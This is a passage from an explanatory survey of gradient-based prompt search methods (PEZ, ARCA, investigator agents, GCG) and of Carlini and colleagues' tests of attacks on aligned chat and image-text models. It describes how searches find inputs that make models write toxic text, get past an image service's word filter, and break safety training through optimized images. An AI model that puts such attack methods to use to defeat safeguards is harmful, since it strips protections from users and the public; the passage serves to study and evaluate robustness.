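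Suppose the soft vector moves away from token a in a straight line, and token b lies at a distance D from a. If the cosine of the angle between that line and the direction from a to b is 0.1, the soft vector has to travel 5D before b is closer than a. (In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04.) Meanwhile, PEZ computes gradients at a and applies them to a vector that is moving farther away. When the nearest token finally changes, the new one may not lower the loss, and PEZ doesn't test it against alternatives the way AutoPrompt does. Several positions may also change in the same step, although each gradient describes the effect of small changes around the old tokens.

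PEZ may also leave a good token after reaching it. In the example, it stops at c only because c lies exactly at the peak of the score. If c had an embedding of 0.9, the slope there would be 0.2, and the soft value would keep rising by 0.02 per step. Past 1.95, it would be closer to d, the worst token. The slope of −4 at d would then push the soft value back to where c is the nearest token, and about 20 steps later it would reach d's range again. A PEZ implementation therefore needs to record the best prompt found along the way. In their classification experiments, Wen and colleagues checked the prompt on held-out examples every 100 steps.

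### Recovering prompts from images

Wen and colleagues mainly used PEZ to find a prompt that makes an image generator produce something like a given picture. They used CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors that are similar when the text describes the image. The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the picture's, so the search never runs the much slower image generator.

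"Hard Prompts Made Easy" tested PEZ on 100 images from each of four collections, searching for eight-token prompts with 3,000 steps per search. Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator with the same text encoder as the CLIP model used in the search, then produced new images from the prompts. A larger CLIP model, which the search had not used, scored how similar the new images were to the originals. The main competitor, CLIP Interrogator, writes a caption with a separate model and adds keywords from a list of over 100,000 phrases and artists' names.

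| Method | Tokens | LAION (web images) | MS COCO (everyday photos) | Celeb-A (portraits) | Lexica.art (AI paintings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| Projection after every step | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| FluentPrompt | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator, shortened | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
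| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

With eight tokens, PEZ scored nearly as well as a specialized tool that used about 77, but it beat the older rule of projecting after every step by only 0.005 to 0.009. With a well-chosen step size, the older rule evidently did not get stuck as it does in the four-token example. The soft prompts scored far below PEZ's hard prompts on all four collections, even though the image generator shares CLIP's text encoder. Free vectors can probably satisfy CLIP's similarity score without being useful input for the generator.

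The prompts mix real words with gibberish. For a picture of a campfire under a starry sky, the prompt contained "milkyway" and "campfire". Longer prompts lowered the loss further but did not always produce better images, and prompts of 16 tokens generalized best. Wen and colleagues could also combine two scenes by joining their prompts, or shorten a long prompt to a few tokens by matching its CLIP vector. In one test, PEZ got around the image service Midjourney's word filter by finding a prompt without the banned word that still reproduced the blocked picture.

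### Prompts for text classification

For text, Wen and colleagues searched for ten tokens to put in front of each input to GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They used FluentPrompt's penalty for unnatural text. The table shows each method's accuracy with the best of three step sizes.

| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News | Amazon (product reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection after every step | 87.56% | 74.36% | 87.75% |
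| FluentPrompt | 88.33% | 74.62% | 87.42% |
| PEZ without the penalty | 88.12% | 77.06% | 87.70% |
| PEZ with the penalty | 88.05% | 76.94% | 87.78% |
| Soft prompt | 93.35% | 92.76% | 94.65% |

PEZ was clearly better only on AG News, by about 2.5 percentage points. All the hard prompts scored far below the soft prompt there, so either the searches missed much better tokens or real tokens cannot perform as well as unconstrained vectors.

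The comparison also leaves out a strong competitor, AutoPrompt with a shortlist of several tokens. The baseline that Wen and colleagues call "AutoPrompt-SGD" projects after every step and, to save forward passes, omits AutoPrompt's shortlist and exact testing. They also tried AutoPrompt with a shortlist of one token, which amounts to accepting the gradient's first choice, and it did worse than projection. The results therefore don't show that PEZ is better than testing a longer shortlist.

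PEZ had a larger advantage when Wen and colleagues tested the five best film-review prompts on other models. On the open model OPT-6.7B, accuracy was 58.7% with the bare template, 61.7% with FluentPrompt's prompts, 65.3% with projection after every step and 72.4% with PEZ and the penalty. On T5-LM-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, the corresponding figures were 52.8%, 55.6%, 56.0% and 63.3%.

The penalty mattered more for news topics. With prompts transferred from GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 XL, PEZ reached 67.6% with the penalty but only 59.5% without it, less than the 63.8% reached by projecting after every step. Without the penalty, results also varied widely between prompts.

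PEZ can work with very little data. Given two labelled examples per news category, it raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy from 58.3% to 70.9% by adding three tokens to the end of the text. That result is an average over 100 runs of about five minutes each. A soft prompt reached 74.9%. With four examples per category, PEZ reached 74.2% and the soft prompt 79.9%.

### Image prompts revisited in 2024

Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) compared PEZ with newer searches in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*. They generated ten images from each of 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, then tried to recover a prompt from every image. PEZ, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) and a random search each ran for 3,000 steps. GCG and the random search both test 512 token swaps per step, but GCG draws its swaps at random from a shortlist based on the gradient, while the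 random search doesn't use a gradient. They also tested AutoDAN, which builds a prompt one token at a time, and two methods that do not search over tokens: BLIP-2, which writes image captions, and PRISM, in which GPT-4o mini repeatedly revises a prompt after seeing the images generated from it.

Williams and colleagues judged the prompts by generating new images from them and measuring how much these differed from the originals. They used FID and KID, two standard distances between sets of images, for which lower is better.

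| Prompt | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 209.8 | −0.001 |
| PRISM | 262.0 | 0.0385 |
| BLIP-2 | 270.1 | 0.0489 |
| PEZ | 280.4 | 0.0482 |

PEZ did about as well as the captioner and better than GCG and random search, which were close to each other. It also needed much less compute per step, with one forward and one backward pass. On similarity to the original prompt's text, PEZ scored 0.346, behind PRISM (0.440), BLIP-2 (0.397) and a version of AutoDAN that favours natural language (0.355).

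However, GCG did better than PEZ on CLIP similarity, the score the searches were maximizing, and every token search scored higher than the prompts that had produced the images. A high CLIP score is therefore weak evidence that a prompt will recreate an image, and PEZ may have succeeded partly because it optimized that score less thoroughly. Williams and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that PEZ's optimizer may keep the prompts on topic by shrinking the vectors slightly at each step.

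GCG and random search hardly improved after about 25 steps, while PEZ was slower but kept finding better prompts. PEZ kept jumping between good and bad prompts, so its typical prompt was much worse than its best, and its results depended on saving the best one.

Williams and colleagues could not explain why PEZ beat GCG here when Zou and colleagues had found the opposite on chat models. They suspect that the models or the shapes of the losses differ. The task may matter too, since an image prompt only has to capture a few themes, while an attack on a chat model usually aims for particular words. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that in a 2023 competition on finding prompts for exact target strings, PEZ and GBDA scored about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the winning team's version of GCG scored 0.987.

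## Searching over prompt and output together: ARCA

In March 2023, Jones and colleagues published autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent (ARCA). It keeps AutoPrompt's loop of ranking tokens by gradient and testing a shortlist. Unlike the methods described so far, which change only the model's input, ARCA searches for a prompt together with the text that the model writes after it.

To audit a model, a developer only has to describe a kind of unwanted behavior, and the program searches for an example. The developer may worry, for instance, that the model continues French text in English, without having a particular prompt or continuation in mind.

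Jones and colleagues raise two objections to filtering a model's outputs during use instead of auditing it beforehand: a filter also blocks harmless outputs that get a bad score, and blocking an output doesn't help when a robot or a car needs an instruction immediately. A false alarm during an audit does little damage because a person can discard it. But an audit that finds nothing doesn't prove the model lacks the behavior.

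### Scoring a behavior

The developer expresses the behavior as an auditing objective φ(x, o), which gives a score to a prompt x and an output o. For the change of language, φ adds a score for how French the prompt is to a score for how English the output is. If the developer wants one particular output, φ is 1 for that output and 0 for all others. The search problem is

$$\max_{(x,o)} \; \phi(x,o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = o$$

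where f(x) is the model's greedy completion, the text it produces by always taking the most probable next token. Without the constraint, the search could pair any French phrase with any English one. A random pair almost never meets the constraint, since each prompt has only one greedy completion of a given length. With three output tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, that is one of about 1.3 × 10^14 possible outputs.

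ARCA can move the output directly towards the behavior and adjust the prompt to match. A program could avoid the constraint by searching over prompts alone and scoring whatever the model writes, but the output would then change only as a side effect of changing the prompt. That gives the search little guidance if the behavior is rare.

The condition f(x) = o has no useful gradient, because the model's choice of the top token jumps from one token to another. Jones and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a term that rewards probable outputs:

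$$\max_{(x,o)} \; \phi(x,o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

Here p(o | x) is the probability of the whole output given the prompt, and λ sets its weight in the objective. Early in the search, the output may be one the model would never generate from that prompt. Raising p(o | x) steers the search toward pairs where the model is likely to generate the output from the prompt.

If an output has a probability of at least 0.5, greedy decoding is guaranteed to produce it. The output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and none of these can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.5. The other tokens at each position share at most 0.5. Since each of them has a nonzero probability, none can match the chosen token, so greedy decoding picks the chosen token at every position.

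When an output's probability is below 0.5, whether the model writes it depends on the competing tokens. An output with token probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.45 has a probability of about 0.38, but the model won't write it if another token has a probability of 0.5 at the last position. An output with three token probabilities of 0.3 has a probability of 0.027, but the model will write it if every competing token is below 0.3. ARCA therefore checks the original condition directly after every change.

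### Why the usual gradient fails for output tokens

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France" and the current output is "is Paris", with one token per word. Replacing "is" affects the output's probability in two ways. The new token may be more or less likely after the prompt, and it may make "Paris" more or less likely.

The gradient with respect to the embedding of "is" contains only the effect on "Paris". The model computes the probabilities for the position after "France" from the prompt alone, and the program then looks up the entry for "is", so the embedding of "is" affects only the predictions of later tokens. No tokens follow "Paris", so the gradient of log p(o | x) with respect to its embedding is zero. A search that relies on this gradient would rank replacements for "Paris" without accounting for whether they fit the text before them.

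The missing information is easy to get, however. One forward pass on the text before a position gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at that position. ARCA splits the score of a candidate token v at output position i accordingly:

$$s_i(v) = \underbrace{\lambda \log p(o_{1:i-1}, v \mid x)}_{\text{exact}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi(x, o') + \lambda \log p(o_{i+1:n} \mid x, o_{1:i-1}, v)}_{\text{estimated}}$$

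Here n is the length of the output, and o′ is the output with v at position i. The exact term measures how likely the output up to and including v is, given the prompt. The estimated term, which ARCA approximates to first order, contains the auditing objective and the probability of the tokens after v.

The exact term can reverse a ranking. Take λ = 1 and suppose that one candidate has a probability of 0.3 after the preceding text and an estimated term of −1, while another has a probability of one in a million and an estimated term of −0.5. The gradient alone favours the improbable candidate. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives totals of about −2.2 and −14.3, and the probable candidate wins easily. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds the probability itself instead of its logarithm, probably by mistake.)

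For a prompt token, ARCA sets the exact term to zero. All of the output comes after the prompt, so the gradient already accounts for the token's effect on it.

### Averaging gradients at random tokens

ARCA also changes how the first-order estimate works. HotFlip and AutoPrompt compute the gradient at the token currently in the text. ARCA puts several random tokens in that position, computes the gradient at each of them and averages the results:

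$$\tilde{s}_{\text{est}}(v) = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{j=1}^{R} e(v) \cdot g(v_j)$$

R is the number of random tokens, e(v) is the candidate's embedding, and g(vⱼ) is the gradient of the estimated term when token vⱼ occupies the position. The formula omits a constant shared by all candidates. The program can process all the random tokens in one batch with a single backward pass.

Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging helps because it makes the estimate less erratic and describes the score over a wider range. In the four-token example, the gradients at a, b, c and d are 2, 1, 0 and −4, and their average is −0.25. The table compares the ranking scores from the gradient at a with those from the average.

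| Token | Embedding | True score | Ranking score, gradient at a | Ranking score, average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 | −0.125 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 2 | −0.25 |
| d | 3 | −2 | 6 | −0.75 |

Averaging moves d, the worst token, from first place to last, but a and b still rank above c, the best token. Exact testing is therefore still necessary, and the shortlist needs three tokens to include c. With a shortlist of two, the search would choose b. AutoPrompt does better at that size because its shortlist contains d and c.

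If ARCA averaged over all four tokens, the ranking would also be the same after every swap, and a search with a shortlist of two would stay at b. Sampling tokens at random makes it less likely that the search gets stuck. With two different tokens sampled at a time, half of the possible pairs would leave out d and give a positive average. The shortlist would then be d and c, and exact testing would find c.

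### The complete search

The program starts from a random prompt and a random output, both of fixed length. It goes through the prompt from left to right and then through the output. At each position it ranks the vocabulary, computes φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x) exactly for the top-ranked tokens, and keeps the token with the highest value. The search ends when the model's greedy completion equals the output and φ is above a chosen threshold. If this doesn't happen within 50 rounds, the search fails.

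Jones and colleagues averaged over 32 random tokens and shortlisted 32 candidates, the most that reliably fit in memory. With a three-token prompt and a three-token output, one round computes exact scores for 192 candidates.

### Finding a prompt for a given output

Jones and colleagues first fixed the output and searched only for a prompt, which they call reversing the model. They used the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 and GPT-J. They did not allow a prompt to share tokens with the output or contain close variants of them, because otherwise the search could succeed by making the model copy or repeat the prompt.

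For the outputs, they took short comments from a dataset of online discussions, keeping those that at least half of the human raters considered toxic. This gave 68 outputs of one token, 332 of two tokens and 592 of three. They ran ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA five times on each output, with prompts of two to eight tokens.

All three methods failed more often than they succeeded on three-token outputs. Some of these outputs may be unreachable, meaning that no prompt makes the model generate them greedily. Jones and colleagues therefore also calculated a normalized success rate, which counts only outputs for which at least one run of any method found a prompt. This rate probably overstates every method's success, because it also excludes reachable outputs that every search missed. It doesn't favour one method over another, though, since all three are scored on the same set of outputs.

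They then repeated the test with the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. In one version, they allowed only lowercase tokens in the prompt, because many of the nonsensical prompts had been lists of capitalized words. The table shows average success rates across prompt lengths, except that the GBDA figures for senators are upper limits.

| Task | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
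| GPT-2, three-token toxic outputs (normalized) | 58% | 29% | 4% |
| GPT-2, senators, any prompt | 72% | 58% | 5% |
| GPT-2, senators, lowercase prompt | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| GPT-J, senators, any prompt | 58% | 50% | 5% |
| GPT-J, senators, lowercase prompt | 41% | 26% | 5% |

ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt was largest on the harder tasks. On GPT-2, the lead was 14 percentage points when the prompt for a senator could contain any token and 25 points when the prompt had to be lowercase.

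These comparisons also test averaging. When the output is fixed, the exact term does not affect the ranking, so the difference between ARCA and AutoPrompt comes from how they compute gradients. But ARCA also uses more computation per swap. Both methods test 32 tokens, but AutoPrompt computes one gradient and ARCA computes 32. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, each swap takes the equivalent of 35 forward passes in AutoPrompt and 128 in ARCA. With the same computation as ARCA, AutoPrompt could have tested about 125 tokens per swap, but Jones and colleagues did not try this. They report that ARCA was much faster overall, presumably because it succeeded sooner. Its successful searches for a prompt that produces a three-token toxic output took 11.5 seconds on average.

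Jones and colleagues took only the most probable token at each position, instead of testing texts sampled from the final probabilities as Guo and colleagues did, so GBDA may have done worse than it could have. To compensate somewhat, they ran eight copies of GBDA at once from different starting points.

### What the prompts revealed

Most of the prompts from these tests were gibberish. To get more readable ones, Jones and colleagues rewarded prompts to which the model assigned high probability, and sometimes fixed the opening words, for example to "She said". They then looked through the results for errors.

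Some of the results are real errors. After "Oklahoma Senator", GPT-2 wrote the name of John Cornyn, who represents Texas. Others are out of date, such as "Rick Scott" after "Florida governor", an office he had left in 2019. But some of the supposed errors follow prompts that have no correct answer, such as "Russia USPS chairman", which combines a foreign country with the American postal service. The search chose that prompt because it made GPT-2 produce a particular senator's name, so the result is weak evidence of what GPT-2 has learned about the senator or would write for an ordinary user.

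A search can also succeed without recovering the original prompt, because many prompts can produce the same text. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested exact recovery on a model with 33 million parameters, using random inputs of one to ten tokens. Given 25 tokens of output text, ARCA recovered the exact input in 1.6% of cases, and the best method, their own SODA, did so in 3.6%. When the searches had the model's full scores for every possible next token, the rates rose to 10.1% for ARCA and 79.5% for SODA. SODA adjusts a continuous score for every token, as GBDA does, but it also shrinks the scores towards zero at each step and periodically restarts. Short texts evidently contain too little information to identify their prompts, but even with the full scores, ARCA missed most of the inputs that SODA found.

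### Leaving the output open

ARCA's exact term matters when the program chooses the output too. In the main test, Jones and colleagues looked for harmless prompts that lead to toxic outputs, without specifying the outputs. Their objective scores each token separately:

$$\phi(x,o) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\big(1 - p_{\text{tox}}(x_i)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{tox}}(o_i)$$

Here m and n are the lengths of the prompt and the output, and p_tox is the probability that a token is toxic, according to a classifier built on BERT. The objective scores single tokens because, when the classifier was applied to whole texts, the search found texts that it wrongly rated as toxic. Scoring single tokens also saves time, as the program can calculate the scores for the whole vocabulary in advance.

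A search succeeded if every prompt token had a toxicity below 0.01, at least one output token had a toxicity above 0.5, and the model generated the output when given the prompt. With 200 random starts per setting, ARCA reliably found such pairs on both models and at all prompt and output lengths tested, while AutoPrompt never found one.

AutoPrompt failed because its gradient does not account for how likely an output token is given the text before it. Only 32 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens reach the shortlist, so it usually contains no plausible continuation to test exactly. The result shows that a joint search over prompt and output needs to compute this likelihood exactly. AutoPrompt was designed for tasks with fixed answers, so the result does not show that it is a poor way to optimize prompts.

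When Jones and colleagues fixed the start of the prompt to a celebrity's name followed by "is a" or "has a", ARCA found hundreds of prompts that GPT-2 completed with derogatory statements about that person. These completions are less surprising when the rest of the prompt hints at them, and many of the published prompts contain terms related to sex or crime that each pass the toxicity limit but clearly lead towards the output. An objective that scores tokens separately cannot detect this.

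Jones and colleagues also searched for French or German prompts with English outputs, and this search had the same weakness. They scored tokens with FastText, a program that estimates which language a text is in. ARCA found such prompts at every length they tried, though less often than it found toxic outputs, and AutoPrompt again found none. In one of ARCA's results, GPT-2 continued "lieu latitude faire" with "to the people".

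However, many of these results don't show a change of language, because the supposedly French prompts repeatedly use words that are also English, such as "latitude", "tenant" and "affluent". In one case the prompt was "par" and the output "allelism", so GPT-2 had completed the English word "parallelism". The search satisfied the objective, but the objective was a poor description of the behavior, so an auditor still has to read the results before concluding anything about the model.

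### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

ARCA can't run on GPT-3, whose weights are not public, so Jones and colleagues tested whether prompts found on GPT-2 also work on GPT-3. They gave the davinci-002 version of GPT-3 100 randomly chosen three-token prompts that GPT-2 completes with two-token toxic comments.

GPT-3 wrote exactly the same output for 4% of the prompts and the same first token for 50%. Jones and colleagues read the outputs and judged 21% to be toxic. They didn't report how often GPT-3 writes toxic text after comparable prompts that did not come from a search. The experiment didn't limit how toxic the prompts could be, and their random sample of such GPT-2 prompts is full of insults, so GPT-3 may have been responding to the tone of the prompt rather than to anything specific that ARCA had found.

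Jones and colleagues also found that prompts for GPT-J read more naturally than prompts for GPT-2, even when the search did not reward readability. Measured with GPT-3, the log-perplexity of the GPT-J prompts was lower by an average of 1.8, which makes their perplexity about one sixth as high. They take this as a sign that prompts become more natural as models grow, but they compared only two models, which differ in more than size.

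### Training a model to do the search

ARCA starts its search from scratch for each new behavior. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), including ARCA co-author Jacob Steinhardt, instead trained a language model to write the prompts. Training data is easy to produce because running a model on a prompt is much simpler than finding a prompt that produces a given response. They gave the target model many ordinary prompts, recorded its responses, and trained the new model, called an investigator, to predict each prompt from its response. Further training rewarded the investigator for prompts that made the desired response more likely.

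The investigator often learned to ask the target to repeat a text, the same shortcut that Jones and colleagues had blocked by banning tokens shared by the prompt and output. Li and colleagues countered it by training in several rounds and penalizing prompts that resembled those from earlier rounds. The resulting prompts are readable, unlike most of ARCA's.

For behaviors described in words, Li and colleagues also search for both an output and a prompt. One model first writes a response that fits the description, and the investigator then writes a prompt to elicit that response. Optimizing the prompt directly for the behavior worked significantly worse. This supports ARCA's basic idea, although ARCA alternates between updating the prompt and the output, while this method settles on the response before looking for a prompt.

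They tested the two-step method on 3,600 descriptions of common misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls. For 85.2% of them, at least one of 25 prompts made Llama-3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta, give an answer that supported the misconception. The same model also judged whether its answers supported the misconceptions, so this figure is less certain than a human count would be.

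## Why the earlier methods failed on chat models

ARCA found its prompts on GPT-2 and GPT-J, which only continue the text they receive. By 2023, most people used aligned chat models. Developers train these further on examples of instructions and good answers (instruction tuning) and on people's ratings of answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), partly so that the models avoid harmful output. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested ARCA and GBDA in a chat setting on one aligned model and two others. Both methods mostly failed on the aligned model, and much of the paper discusses whether that failure is meaningful.

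### Acting at a distance

A chat program does not pass a user's message to the model on its own. It joins all the messages of a conversation into one text and inserts fixed tokens that mark who is speaking. The last of them opens the model's reply. The attacker therefore controls only part of the input:

$$\mathrm{Gen}(P_{pre} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{post})$$

Gen is the text the model generates, X is the attacker's text, P_pre and P_post are the fixed text before and after X, and ‖ joins two texts.

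In Jones and colleagues' experiments, P_post (the text after the tokens chosen by the search) was empty, so those tokens came directly before the output. That allows tricks such as ending a prompt with "par" to make the model write "allelism". In a chat, the markers between the user's message and the reply separate the two halves of the word, and the chosen tokens have to influence the reply from farther away.

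For each test, Carlini and colleagues took a harmless conversation from Open Assistant, a dataset of conversations between a person and an assistant, and cut it off after a few rounds. The target was a toxic text of one to three tokens from the data of Jones and colleagues. The search could insert up to 30 tokens, either after the user's question ("nearby") or before it ("distant"). The models always generated their most probable next token, and an attack succeeded if the target appeared anywhere in the reply.

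The three models were GPT-2, LLaMA (a Meta model that Carlini and colleagues describe as trained to chat but not aligned) and Vicuna, an aligned version of LLaMA.

| Model | Aligned | ARCA, nearby | ARCA, distant | GBDA, nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 84% | 67% | 16% |
| LLaMA | No | 61% | 2% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 8% | 6% | 1% |

ARCA's success rate with nearby tokens was 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, which suggests that alignment works well. With distant tokens, however, ARCA did no better on LLaMA than on Vicuna. Those results alone would make LLaMA, which had no safety training, look at least as robust as Vicuna.

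The Vicuna figures are less certain, partly because the test searched for a word and so also counted replies that were not really toxic. Carlini and colleagues found fewer than ten such replies, including one with an insult retracted as a joke and another with a note that such language was inappropriate. It is also unclear which safety training the model had, because the paper cites the original Vicuna but its appendix links to StableVicuna, a version that another developer trained further with RLHF.

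Carlini and colleagues did not test HotFlip or Wallace and colleagues' trigger search because they considered ARCA a stronger version of both. They also did not test AutoPrompt, which later scored much higher on chat models with a different objective.

### Robust models or weak attacks

When a search finds no input that produces the target, either the model is robust, meaning no such input exists within the allowed limits, or the search missed it. Researchers had run into this problem many times with image classifiers. Developers would publish a defence along with an attack that failed against it, and someone else would later break the defence with a better attack.

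Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to tell the two explanations apart. They change the defended classifier slightly so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then run the original attack on it. They keep every layer except the last and train a new last layer to separate images very close to the original from images at the edge of the permitted change. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every image at the edge is a known adversarial example. An attack that finds no adversarial example here is too weak to support any claim about the original classifier.

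The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. They compare a failed test to an error in a proof. The theorem may still be true, but the proof is no longer a reason to believe it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) that many evaluations of image attacks still use unverified programs and unequal computing budgets, and can give a false sense of security.

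### A test with known solutions

Carlini and colleagues adapted the idea to text. Instead of changing the model, they looked for solutions by brute force, a method they took from Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They built each test in three steps:

1. They took a short piece of text from Wikipedia, put many different token sequences in front of it and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next each time.
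2. They kept pieces of text after which GPT-2 nearly always wrote the same thing, but occasionally something else.
3. They made the rarest of these outputs the target.

GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but it may write a closing bracket instead if the text before the name contains an open bracket, as in "The first name [Barack". When the closing bracket is the target, a prompt search has to find text to put before "Barack" that makes the model produce it.

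The targets had a probability of one in a million. The search could choose 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, and the targets also varied in length, which gave eight sets of tests. Even two free tokens allow about 2.5 billion combinations with GPT-2's vocabulary. When there were too many combinations to test, Carlini and colleagues tried a random sample of a million sequences, so their "brute force" search was largely random guessing.

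They then ran ARCA and GBDA on the same problems. Any solution counted, not only the one that brute force had found. They also let the searches use more tokens than the original solution had, because the scores were so low.

| Tokens allowed, compared with the original solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
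| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% because it supplied the problems, so the comparison with ARCA is not fair. It also used far more forward passes than ARCA normally does. With the settings of Jones and colleagues (32 candidates per position and at most 50 rounds), ARCA would test up to 32,000 texts on a problem with 20 free tokens. If one random text in a million works, 32,000 random texts would include a solution about 3% of the time. By this rough estimate, ARCA's 11.1% is better than chance, but it failed on almost nine in ten problems known to have a solution.

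### What follows from the failure

The argument of Carlini and colleagues has four steps:

1. If a search fails on a model, either no solution exists or the search missed it.
2. On the test problems, a solution certainly exists, yet ARCA missed it 89% of the time and GBDA 97% of the time.
3. A search that misses most known solutions on GPT-2 will probably also miss many solutions on an aligned chat model, if there are any.
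4. The failure of ARCA and GBDA on Vicuna is therefore poor evidence that Vicuna is robust.

When ARCA fails to find an input that makes Vicuna write a particular target, that is weak evidence that no such input exists. Suppose the chance that one exists is 50%, and that ARCA would find it 11.1% of the time when it does. After ARCA fails, the chance should fall only to about 47%. If the search found existing inputs 95% of the time, the same failure would lower the chance to about 5%.

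The third step is the least certain, because Carlini and colleagues ran the tests only on GPT-2. A brute-force search on a larger model would have taken too much compute. Zimmermann and colleagues avoid this gap by testing the attack on nearly the same network they want to evaluate. Still, ARCA seems unlikely to be better at finding rare solutions on Vicuna than on GPT-2, since it did far worse on Vicuna in the main experiment.

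The test problems are also designed to be so hard that only roughly one random text in a million solves them. ARCA would probably have found more inputs that made Vicuna write toxic words if they were common, so its failure is some evidence that they are rare, although a determined attacker needs only one.

None of this shows that aligned models can be broken. Brute force found only harmless, unusual outputs from GPT-2. Readers could easily think it had broken Vicuna, because the paper's abstract says that brute force can find adversarial inputs where existing attacks fail, directly after a remark about aligned text models. ARCA's 8% success rate is better evidence that Vicuna can be broken. Apart from the few miscounted replies, each success is an actual input that made an aligned model write a toxic word.

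### The same attack with images

Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images as well as text. These models turn an image into a series of vectors and pass them to a language model alongside the token embeddings. The next-token probabilities are differentiable with respect to the pixels, so an attacker can optimize the image by ordinary gradient descent without having to choose tokens.

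Each attack started from an image of random pixels and adjusted it to make a toxic text from the same dataset more probable. The conversations again came from Open Assistant. The attack succeeded every time on all four models. The table also gives the average size of the change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

| Model | Success rate | Average change to the image |
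|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| Mini GPT-4, instruction-tuned | 100% | 2.51 |
| Mini GPT-4, RLHF | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the image changes needed to attack it were only about three to five times smaller. In one example, a model wrote a polite letter of complaint when its input included a random image, and an abusive letter when the image was optimized.

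Mini GPT-4 is the most informative case because its developers added images to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. LLaVA's developers trained its language model further when they added images, which may have weakened its safety training, but that cannot explain the result for Mini GPT-4. Some sequences of input vectors therefore make Vicuna write toxic text. The reply also comes after the image and the fixed markers, so the markers alone do not prevent an attacker from controlling it.

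However, the vectors that an image produces need not match any token. In the news classification test of Wen and colleagues, vectors that didn't have to match tokens did far better than any tokens the searches found. A model could in principle be vulnerable to attack through images and still be safe against every possible text.

Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjecture that a better text search may be able to make an otherwise aligned model produce harmful output. Their evidence is that the image attacks found harmful input vectors, and that in the known-solution tests the current searches missed texts that exist. They also ask that future attacks pass these tests before anyone relies on those attacks to judge a model's safety.

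Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) first confirmed the conjecture a month later, and newer models are also vulnerable. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster version of the search, and the current version of the paper reports an average success rate of 78.1% on five aligned open-weight models released between July 2023 and February 2026.

### Distance from the reply

The known-solution tests showed how weak the searches were but not why they were weak. Carlini and colleagues stress the distance between the attacker's tokens and the reply, the only likely cause they varied in an experiment. Moving the attacker's tokens from after the question to before it lowered ARCA's success rate from 84% to 67% on GPT-2 and from 61% to 2% on LLaMA. On Vicuna, the rate fell from 8% to 6%, which is within the margins of error.

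Carlini and colleagues included the fixed markers in every run, so they did not test the markers' effect separately. They compare their results with those of Jones and colleagues, whose search succeeded less than 40% of the time on GPT-2 even though it controlled every token before the output. They attribute the "(much) lower" rates in their own experiment to the markers, but this doesn't fit their 84% success rate on GPT-2, which is more than twice as high despite the markers. Other differences between the experiments probably matter more. Carlini and colleagues allowed 30 tokens instead of at most eight, and they counted the toxic word anywhere in the reply instead of requiring an exact output.

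Later work on GCG suggests that the effect of distance depends on the model and the task. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tested ten optimized tokens at different places in film reviews. The attack on an undefended classifier succeeded 26% of the time with the tokens at the start, 58% with them nine tenths of the way through, and 97% with them at the end. The classifier computes its answer from the vector at the last position, so tokens near the end can affect the answer more directly.

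On chat models the difference is smaller and sometimes goes the other way. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) ran GCG on 100 harmful requests per model, with the optimized tokens either before or after the request. GPT-4 judged whether the replies were harmful.

| Model | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 40% |
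| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 10% | 11% |

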